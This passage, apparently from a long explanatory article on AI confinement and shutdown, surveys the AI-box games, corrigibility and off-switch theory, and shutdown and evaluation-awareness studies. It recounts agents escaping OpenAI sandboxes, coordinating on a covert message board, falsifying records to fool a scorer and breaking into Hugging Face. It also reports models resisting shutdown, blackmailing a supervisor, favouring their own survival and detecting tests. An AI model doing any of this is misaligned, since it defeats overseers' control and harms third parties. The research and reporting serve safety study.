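$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each conversation carries a 1% risk that the guard releases the machine, the chance of a release is 63% after a hundred conversations and over 99% after five hundred. But Yudkowsky's post gives no reason to think the risk is 1% rather than one in a billion. A guard who learns from near misses, or who hands over to a colleague every week, might also lower the risk.

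### The AI-box games

People kept telling Yudkowsky that they could simply refuse to let an AI out, and in 2002 he began testing this with them in role-played games. He played the AI, his opponent played a gatekeeper, and they typed to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hadn't let the AI out by the end, Yudkowsky would pay a small sum. *AI-Box Experiments*, which he posted to the Extropians list in July, describes the first two games. Nathan Russell played in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let the AI out.

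People then began to offer Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games, after checking that his opponents could afford to lose the money. He wrote in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he won the first and lost the next two, which brought his total to three wins in five games. He then stopped, because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. His only hint about his method was that there was no clever trick and he "just did it the hard way".

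Neither player could reveal anything except the result. Yudkowsky explained that if people could read the winning argument, they would tell themselves it wouldn't have worked on them. The secrecy also means nobody can check whether he won with something a real AI could use. The protocol he wrote after the first two games helped the AI's player in some ways. The gatekeeper had to keep talking, could not consult friends, and had to accept the AI player's account of any test. If the gatekeeper demanded a cure for cancer, the AI's player could simply declare that it had provided one, whereas a real guard could have sent the cure to a laboratory. In other ways the protocol was harder on the AI than real life would be. A real machine could escape through a trick or an accident, but the game counted only a deliberate decision to release it.

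Both players also knew that no real AI would be released. A gatekeeper might give up $10 because the conversation was entertaining, or because the other player had argued well. Yudkowsky's two losses came when his opponents had much more money at stake, which fits that explanation, although one opponent in the higher-stakes games did give in. Yudkowsky chose whom to play, so the five games weren't a random sample. Even in a random sample, three wins out of five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

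Other people took up the game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player who had lost before credited his success to emotional trickery. He thought no easy trigger worked on everyone, so the AI's player had to find one that worked on the particular opponent. Some people who said that nothing could persuade them changed their minds within hours, which is some reason to distrust such claims. But these games give very little idea of how a machine would do against a guard with something real to protect.

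### Products on the internet

The isolated computer was already unrealistic in 1999. In the post that described it, Yudkowsky wrote that the first AI of this kind would more likely run on a supercomputer or across a network of many machines. Companies later connected their models to the internet as products because customers wanted software that could search the web and write and run programs. No model had to persuade anyone to release it. Vinge anticipated this better with his argument about competition than with his argument about speed, since a model that can use a browser is worth more than an isolated one.

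Companies still tried to confine models during training and testing by running agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent's commands can affect. In July 2026, many agents got out of OpenAI's sandboxes and broke into another company's systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. In each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it applies to its products so that it could see the models' full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet, but they could install software through an internal service that could reach the internet to download packages.

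The agents found they could use this service to leave each other notes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the resulting message board, and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

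#### What the agents were after

The agents seem to have been aiming for a passing score, something their training had rewarded. Many of the ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

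Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped that material on Hugging Face would show how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the flags they already had would have passed without the break-in.

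OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motives slightly differently. OpenAI said a main motive was to look up solutions online. METR thought the agents were trying more to understand the scorer than to steal answers, partly because many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. METR's version fits the messages better, but METR did not read most of them itself. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

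This is a problem for Drexler's proposal that people examine the machine's results before using them. Even if the machine had been perfectly confined, the investigators would have had far more material than they could read.

#### What they reached

On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts already exposed on the public internet, and posted them on the board. The next day agents combined stolen access with previously unknown software flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. They did so on 41 production servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. Less than 13 hours after getting into the first server, they had administrative access across several groups of servers. They downloaded four private code repositories, copied some private data, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face found no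 sign of changes to public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

Agents also attacked OpenAI, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. Some of the agents in this later attack ran on a different internal model and used means of escape that agents in earlier runs had left behind. An alert that day led OpenAI to the activity, and on 20 July OpenAI connected it to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced four days earlier. OpenAI reported that the events did not affect its customers' data.

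The agents did not have to persuade a human guard. Many tried to falsify the record of their own actions, but in the cases METR examined, they said they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. When one agent suggested politely e-mailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea as social engineering.

The agents put pressure on each other. METR found that some recruited others for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' chances of passing. OpenAI described an agent that paused because it recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. This was the nearest equivalent in July to the guard Yudkowsky had imagined, who gives in gradually over a long conversation, although the agent gave up its objection after one message.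 Other agents called the attack unethical and left.

The agents were far slower than Vinge's captive, which would have lived through almost 14,000 years in five days. Even if all 1,200 agents had run for the whole five days, which they did not, their combined running time would have been about 16 years. Their advantage came from their numbers and from sharing what they found. METR concluded that together they reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

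### Whether better engineering would have held them

Many security specialists would say that July's events show only that the test environment was badly built. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test* quotes Andrew Chipman of ProCircular, a cybersecurity company, who said that OpenAI should have physically separated the environment from the public internet. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the main lessons predate the incident, starting with the need to isolate anything that executes code. It describes the attacker's techniques as familiar, though used with new speed and autonomy.

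OpenAI's own record strongly supports this view. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the software service as a message board, but advised that the run need not stop. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what to look for. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

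So the incident did not test a sealed machine, and can't show that one would have escaped. It does count against the idea that ordinary repairs are enough. After the software service failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and rebuilt the service. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again through a flaw OpenAI hadn't known about.

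Physical separation would have closed that route, but it would also have made the sandbox less useful, because some of the work OpenAI wanted agents to do involved installing software or reading web pages. In its technical report, OpenAI described its controls as a balance between security and utility. Vinge's argument about rules also applies to confinement, since a stricter system does less and people are tempted to build a looser one. A developer can feel that temptation even without a rival, because its own researchers want their experiments to run.

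OpenAI's plan for the future relies on several independent barriers, so that a single failure doesn't let an agent escape. If three barriers each stop nine attempts in ten and fail independently, only one attempt in a thousand gets through all of them. That might be acceptable for a single agent, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. With 20,000 attempts, about twenty would succeed, and when agents share a message board, one success can let the others out too. Independence is also hard to achieve. In July the agents used the same service to get software, talk to each other and reach the internet.

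Other companies have had the same problem as OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that Anthropic had described similar cases of agents leaving sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents of misbehavior across the major AI companies. One careless team therefore can't be the whole explanation. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". His claim that it is impractical has held up well for agents that need many connections to do their work. The evidence that it is intrinsically so is much weaker, because developers have had little reason to build a fully sealed sandbox.

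### The response

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. At the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company described the cost and delay to its research as significant. If Vinge was right about competition, a company can't accept such setbacks for long unless its rivals face them too.

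A law could put every large developer under the same requirements. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident as an example of why it was needed. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their AI systems. This ability would matter most after confinement had failed.

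## Whether an advanced AI could be switched off

The controls that the AI Kill Switch Act calls for would help only if they worked and someone was willing to use them. People doubted both long before 2026.

Turing raised the subject in 1951, when he told radio listeners that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. I. J. Good thought this would be harder. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) quotes a 1970 passage in which Good imagined a machine that advises people on who should operate it. The machine recommends operators, suggests paying them well, and picks older men who don't worry about losing their jobs. Then it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, later imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on a machine's motivation, as they do with politicians.

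The film *Terminator 2* (1991) shows a much faster version, in which the military computer Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and Skynet starts a nuclear war to stop them.

In his March 1997 article, Warwick described how a machine could be hard to switch off even if it did nothing to resist. He imagined a defense system that answers an attack without human action, and wrote that switching it off would leave its own side "very vulnerable". He thought switching off the internet was impossible because it was too big and people depended on it too much. Vinge's argument about bans raises a similar difficulty. He thought a ban would only let somebody else get ahead, even if every government understood and feared the threat.

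A machine might stop people from switching it off, or people might decide that the consequences of doing so would be too severe. Researchers have developed theory about the first possibility and have started to test it on real models. The second is still mostly a political argument.

### Why a chess robot would resist

Good gave no reason why his machine would want to stay on. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave one that requires neither self-awareness nor a survival instinct. Omohundro (2008) opened with a chess-playing robot that would resist being turned off unless its designers were very careful. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) explained that a robot that is off plays no more chess, so by its own standards almost anything that keeps it running is an improvement. Omohundro thought this applied to any sufficiently powerful system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its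 goal, whether its makers used neural networks or theorem provers.

Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of finishing a job if people leave it alone, and there is a 10% chance that somebody turns it off first. Its chance of finishing is then 81%, and disabling the switch would raise it to 90%. The calculation is the same whether the job is winning at chess or fetching coffee.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized this into a thesis called instrumental convergence, which holds that certain sub-goals, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, would help a system achieve a very wide range of final goals. A system designed with a harmless goal may therefore still resist the people who designed it.

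The thesis implies that a system has a reason to resist being switched off, but not how strong that reason is. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a system may have several goals, and that one of them could be respect for what people want. The robot above would leave its switch alone if it cared more about doing as people ask than about the nine percentage points it gains by disabling the switch. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so a system with such goals has a reason not to cause one. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, examined the thesis with decision theory and found that even randomly chosen desires favor some kinds of choice, including those that leave less to chance. This lends the thesis some support, because a switch in somebody else's hands leaves something to chance.

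Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that trained systems could be very likely to avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar situations. They assumed that training does not limit what a system values in situations it has never met. Under that assumption, for every set of values that favors shutting down, many equally likely sets favor doing something else. Thorstad rejects the assumption because current models carry lessons over to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

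### A system that accepts correction

If an advanced AI would resist being switched off by default, its designers have to remove that resistance. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) named the problem, calling a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Yudkowsky was one of the paper's four authors.

In Thorstad's summary, a corrigible system tolerates or helps attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Good's machine, which chose its own operators, would fail the requirement not to manipulate or deceive long before anyone tried to turn it off.

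Soares and colleagues looked for a scoring rule that would produce this behavior. Suppose a robot expects to earn 7 points by carrying on with its work, and its designers award it points for shutting down when they press a button. If the award is 5 points, the robot has a reason to keep them away from the button. If it is 9, the robot has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by misbehaving. At exactly 7 it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to mend the button if it breaks. The designers would also have to keep adjusting the award as the value of carrying on changed. Soares and colleagues found that no proposal met all their requirements, and called the problem "wide-open".

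*The Shutdown Problem*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, later made the difficulty more precise. Its three theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. One condition is that the agent cares only about what happens afterward, and not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad thinks a decent agent would break this condition once someone had asked it to stop. His dog, for example, drops things it has found in the street when he tells it to, even though it would like to eat them. A request to stop also carries information, since people who urgently want a machine to stop may have noticed something that the machine hasn't.

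Thornley's own remedy is to train agents to have no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time. In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way to collect coins in simple grid games, and the method worked almost perfectly in those games. Thorstad objects that such agents can collect far less. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, an ordinary agent extends the game and collects 100, while an agent that picks each length half the time averages 50.5. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown the danger to be great enough to justify such losses.

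### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explores making the robot unsure of what people want. The robot's only aim is to benefit a particular human, but it doesn't know exactly what would do so. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Say the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance of costing the human 10. Switching off is worth 0. The values of acting at once and of asking a human who knows which case it is are:

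$$\text{Act: } 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-10) = 4$$

$$\text{Ask: } 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$$

The robot does best by asking. The extra 3 points come from the cases in which the human stops it from doing harm. The off switch is valuable to the robot because the human presses it for a reason. If the robot treated the human's decision as a random event, it would gain nothing by asking.

If the robot is certain that the action is good, acting and asking are both worth 10, and the switch is worth nothing to it. The benefit also shrinks if the human makes mistakes. Suppose the human blocks a good action, or allows a bad one, with probability $e$. Asking is then worth

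$$0.7 \times 10(1-e) - 0.3 \times 10e = 7 - 10e$$

With a 10% error rate, asking is worth 6, which is still more than acting at once. At 30%, both are worth 4, and at higher error rates the robot serves the human better by ignoring the switch. The table shows the same calculation for a more confident robot.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a human who never errs | Asking is better if the human errs less often than |
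|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

In this example, the robot defers only while it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. That can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also modelled a more realistic human, who rarely errs when a lot is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

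A superintelligent machine would often be right to think that people make more mistakes than it does. It could therefore ignore its off switch even if it wanted only what is good for them. It would still have some reason to listen to people, because they might know something it didn't.

The game also starts with a robot whose goal is to benefit the human. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a language model has this goal, so researchers have to test what models do when someone tries to shut them down.

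### Shutdown tests on language models

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, first reported results from the best-known test in 2025. In the full study, which Thorstad summarizes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of math problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

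Those rates come from a version in which the models had no instruction to accept shutdown. With an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that they should comply even if it interfered with their task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

#### Finishing the task or misreading it

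Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were simply confused about which instruction took priority. They built a similar test and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied 7% of the time in the original version and 84% of the time when the instructions told it to allow a shutdown. When they stated clearly that shutdown came before the math and explained what complying involved, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied in all 1,000 runs with a notice that its operators would wipe it and install a newer model.

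The same wording removed resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers. Gemini's written reasoning often included the suspicion that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle, as it did in 89% of the remaining failures after the first warning.

Palisade's researchers agree that the models were mainly trying to finish their task, and did not claim to have found a general will to survive. But Omohundro gave his chess robot the same motive, so this explanation supports the theory of instrumental convergence. The possibility that the models misread the notice is a stronger objection to the theory, because a model that takes the notice for a riddle isn't resisting anyone. Gemini's reasoning suggests that both explanations are partly right.

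Commentators still disagree about how reassuring the clearer instructions are. Nanda finds them reassuring because people can set limits for a model whose goals come from its instructions. Critics reply that developers would need to foresee and forbid every undesirable shortcut. Thorstad notes that the Palisade study used a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and that most of the resistance to shutdown came from one of the thirteen models.

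Some other results are harder to explain as attempts to finish a task. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude 4 read fictional e-mails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Most models that Anthropic tested still used blackmail when they were given no particular goal and told that their replacement would have the same priorities. Anthropic suspected that the causes were a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the setup.

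Fortune (2026) described a working paper from the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses in which researchers gave seven models a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven disobeyed the task to keep the other model running, so they can't have been acting to complete the task. Their own survival wasn't at stake either.

#### Judging one's own replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models by asking them to decide whether to replace an AI system with one that had slightly better test scores. Each model judged the same case twice, once in the role of the system facing replacement and once as the proposed successor. The researchers counted it as self-preservation bias if a model opposed the replacement as the current system but recommended it as the successor.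 They used this indirect test because training may have taught models to say no when asked whether they want to survive.

Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of the 1,000 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5%, and a version of Grok 4 the highest, at 77.7%. Models in the threatened role often invented switching costs that they dismissed in the other role. The bias was strongest when the successor was less than two percentage points better, and it fell when models reasoned for longer before answering. Greater general capability did not reduce it. GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5.1 on a hard science test, but its rate was 61.3%, compared with 20.3% for GPT-5.1.

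It's unclear how much of this has to do with survival. Models are good at playing the roles people give them, and a lawyer who argues for whichever side hires her would score 100% on the same test. A candidate system that recommends itself also has nothing to preserve. The test does show that a company shouldn't ask a model whether to replace it.

#### Stop requests in the middle of real work

The newest results are less dramatic. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of agents doing programming work, including 50 sessions with real developers. In 63,000 trials, they tested seven current models with six kinds of request, citing reasons such as a cancelled task or an emergency elsewhere. An agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

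Agents failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of trials, depending on the set of tasks. The highest single rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on every set of tasks. These agents received a direct request to stop, so the results don't show that models have improved since Palisade's test. At a rate of 0.3%, about 60 of 20,000 agents would continue after an operator asked them to stop.

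Some of the failures look like the single-mindedness that Omohundro predicted. In the developer sessions, 61% of failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine, and about a quarter of the agents that failed wrote that the task came first. When Kimi K3 received a message to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, it treated the low budget as a reason to hurry. Other failures look more like confusion. In almost a fifth of the failures in the developer sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

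The signature check mattered a great deal. In an earlier set of trials without it, failures on one set of tasks rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5. Most of these agents kept working without announcing a refusal, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would miss them. But obeying every message isn't safe either. When the researchers hid fake stop requests in files that the agents had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, whereas Fable 5 stopped in one and Qwen in none. An off switch that anybody can use is a security flaw, and an agent that can't tell who sent a stop request will either ignore some real requests or obey some fake ones.

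Models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested. Other models acting as judges easily recognized the trials based on standard programming tests as evaluations, but were less sure about the developer sessions, which they rated about as suspicious as ordinary use.

The researchers acknowledge that the largest gap in their work is that they tested whether agents stop when told to, but not whether agents prevent the request from being made. Good's machine would have received a perfect score, because its well-paid and contented operators would have had no reason to ask it to stop.

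### What people would lose by stopping

All these tests depend on the model's cooperation, but a developer can normally end the program without it. OpenAI's staff could have done so after the June alert that preceded the break-in at Hugging Face, but they misjudged the danger. No agent talked them out of a shutdown, and their mistake was more ordinary than the failures Good and Warwick had in mind.

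Warwick was thinking of people who understand the danger but depend on the technology too much to stop using it. Some of this dependence already exists inside AI companies. OpenAI's researchers, for example, showed that they would give up a lot to keep their coding agents. But Warwick's examples were extreme ones, such as the internet, which has no single owner who could switch it off. A company that finds a fault in its newest model can withdraw it and let customers go back to the previous one. That becomes much harder if the previous model has the same fault, or if people have forgotten how to do the work themselves.

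Vinge's argument is about whether people can refrain from building the next system. A pause would leave existing tools in use but weaken the developer's position relative to its rivals. Lukeprog's timeline shows that others had made this argument before Vinge. In 1966 a writer named Cade predicted that major nations would have to hand control to machines or be dominated by nations that had. Moravec wrote in 1988 that people had very little choice but to rush toward intelligent machines if their culture was to remain viable.

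Rival companies could stop too, but even a well-meant agreement to slow down is legally risky, because antitrust law is meant to prevent companies from jointly holding back what they sell. In 2026, leaders of several AI companies publicly supported slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work didn't have to wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

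Two months later, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. *Claims Journal* reported on 12 November that they had asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and cited the companies' own warnings about the danger. If the nonprofits won, the order would bind five American developers and none in China. Vinge expected this kind of ban to fail.

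An agreement between governments could reach further. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but the compact would set out principles, and a country could accept all of them without giving up any training runs.

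None of this tests Vinge's claim. People on both sides of these disputes have repeated it or tried to get around it, but no major government has forbidden developing the most advanced AI, so nobody has seen how the others would respond. OpenAI's pause after the July break-in was voluntary, temporary and limited to one company. It showed that a developer can stop for a while at a significant cost, but it revealed little about what happens when stopping is compulsory.

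The claim also conflates failing to prevent a technology with failing to delay it. Somebody else may well build what one country forbids, but if the next developer is a year behind, the ban has delayed the technology by a year. The value of that delay depends on how people use the time and whether the developer who catches up is more careless than the one who stopped.

Bans on other technologies have had mixed results. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous program to make them, much as Vinge would have predicted. Nuclear weapons offer at least as great a military advantage, yet only nine countries have them, although President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be as many as 25 by the 1970s. Enrichment plants are easier for inspectors to look for than a few laboratories are. The largest AI training runs are more like enrichment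 plants, since they need huge numbers of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. A finished model is much easier to hide, because anyone who obtains its weights can copy them.

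## Self-awareness as the moment of danger

Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it cannot win games while it is off, whereas Skynet, in *Terminator 2*, resists because it has become self-aware. Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August 1997, twenty-five days after it goes online. It works very well as a defense computer until that moment, when it becomes an enemy.

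Vinge's 1993 essay described the arrival of superhuman AI in a similar way. He thought it would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, and imagined them protesting that their previous models had all been "catatonic" and that they were "just tweaking some parameters". He wrote that if enough computers were networked, it might seem as if everything people had made had suddenly woken up. In October 1997, a member of the Extropians list pointed out that the idea of a network waking up was older. In Arthur C. Clarke's 1965 story "Dial F for Frankenstein", the telephone system reaches "criticality" and acquires "a weird sort of consciousness".

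Vinge also made the runaway depend on this awakening. He wrote that if Roger Penrose and John Searle were right that machines could not have minds, there would be very powerful hardware, but nothing would ever "wake up" and there would be no runaway. He reasoned that people would be unable to automate the design of better hardware, which concerns what machines can do rather than whether they have experiences. He also put "wake up" in quotation marks, so he may not have meant it literally. Even so, a reader could easily conclude that a machine without a mind was safe.

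Warwick didn't treat consciousness as a condition for machines to become dangerous, and thought they would overtake people precisely because they were different. A 1990s essay in Prospect developed the argument further. It noted that mammals replaced the dinosaurs without first reproducing all their attributes, and argued that a machine without human consciousness could decide to eliminate people without feeling guilty. The essay also explained how such a machine might come to defend itself. If its makers tell it to keep itself in repair, it will look for things that could go wrong, including people who are able to interfere with it.

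### Why researchers dropped the awakening

The best-known rejection of the idea came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) wrote that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By quality he meant how well a decision serves the objective people have given the machine, and that objective may leave out things people care about. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran at Oxford, republished the comment.

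Russell traced the danger to optimization. If a system controls many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a program that schedules delivery drivers solely to maximize the number of parcels delivered each day will cut the drivers' rest to nothing, because each hour of rest means fewer deliveries and the objective gives rest no value. The program will do this whether or not it experiences anything.

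Searle defended the older view in a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, arguing that computers have no real beliefs, desires or motives and so can't be motivated to turn on people. MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that Searle had identified real ambiguities in the concept of mind but had barely touched Bostrom's argument. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell followed Omohundro in attributing a machine's resistance to shutdown to its objective rather than to any wish to stay alive. Searle may well be right that a chess program doesn't want to win, but it will still beat nearly everyone who plays it. His objection would be reassuring only if the lack of desires limited what a machine could do.

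Self-awareness is also useless as a warning sign. There is no agreed test for inner experience, and a language model's own reports are weak evidence because it has learned from text in which people describe their experiences, and developers can train it to affirm or deny having any. In Vinge's version, earlier models show no sign of the coming change, so observers would have nothing to watch for. Researchers needed something they could measure in the models they already had.

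### Situational awareness

Much of that research is now about situational awareness, a model's usable knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. A model with a lot of it can work out that it is a language model, that it can't see the room the user is in, and that a message probably came from a test rather than a customer. It can then use these facts to choose what to do. None of this implies consciousness, since a phone also uses its own location without, as far as anyone knows, experiencing anything.

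Situational awareness is easy to confuse with two narrower abilities, self-recognition and introspection. Self-recognition means picking out oneself or one's own work, as some animals do in a mirror and some models do when they identify text they wrote. Introspection means reporting on an internal state in a way that depends on that state. A patient who reads on her chart that she has a fever learns a fact about herself, but she is introspecting only if she reports that she feels hot.

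One way to measure situational awareness is to ask a model about itself. Rudolf Laine and colleagues did this in 2024 with the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some ask for facts about the model. Others ask it to predict its own behavior, recognize its own writing, or follow instructions that depend on knowing what it is. All sixteen models tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. The factual questions have an obvious weakness, which is that a developer can train a model to give its name and maker. It is harder to train a model to tell tests from real use, and whether it can do so matters more.

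### Telling a test from real use

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect record scores 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. On transcripts of agents at work, models reached 0.95.

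In a newer benchmark, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), twelve models each read 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and answered up to five either-or questions about each transcript. A transcript's score was the share of the model's answers that pointed to a test. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat that company's older ones. Claude's 0.89 can't be compared with the human 0.92, because the transcripts are different and Li and colleagues give no human score for theirs.

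These scores show what models can do when asked. Developers also check how often models bring up the subject unprompted. Li and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to a third of runs in one set of tests for scheming, and that the rate for Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 mentioned it significantly more often than earlier models had. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

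A model's answers may be a poor guide to what it has detected. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) searched six open-weight models for a pattern of internal activity that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. They found one in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness, and the strength of the internal pattern barely predicted which answers did.

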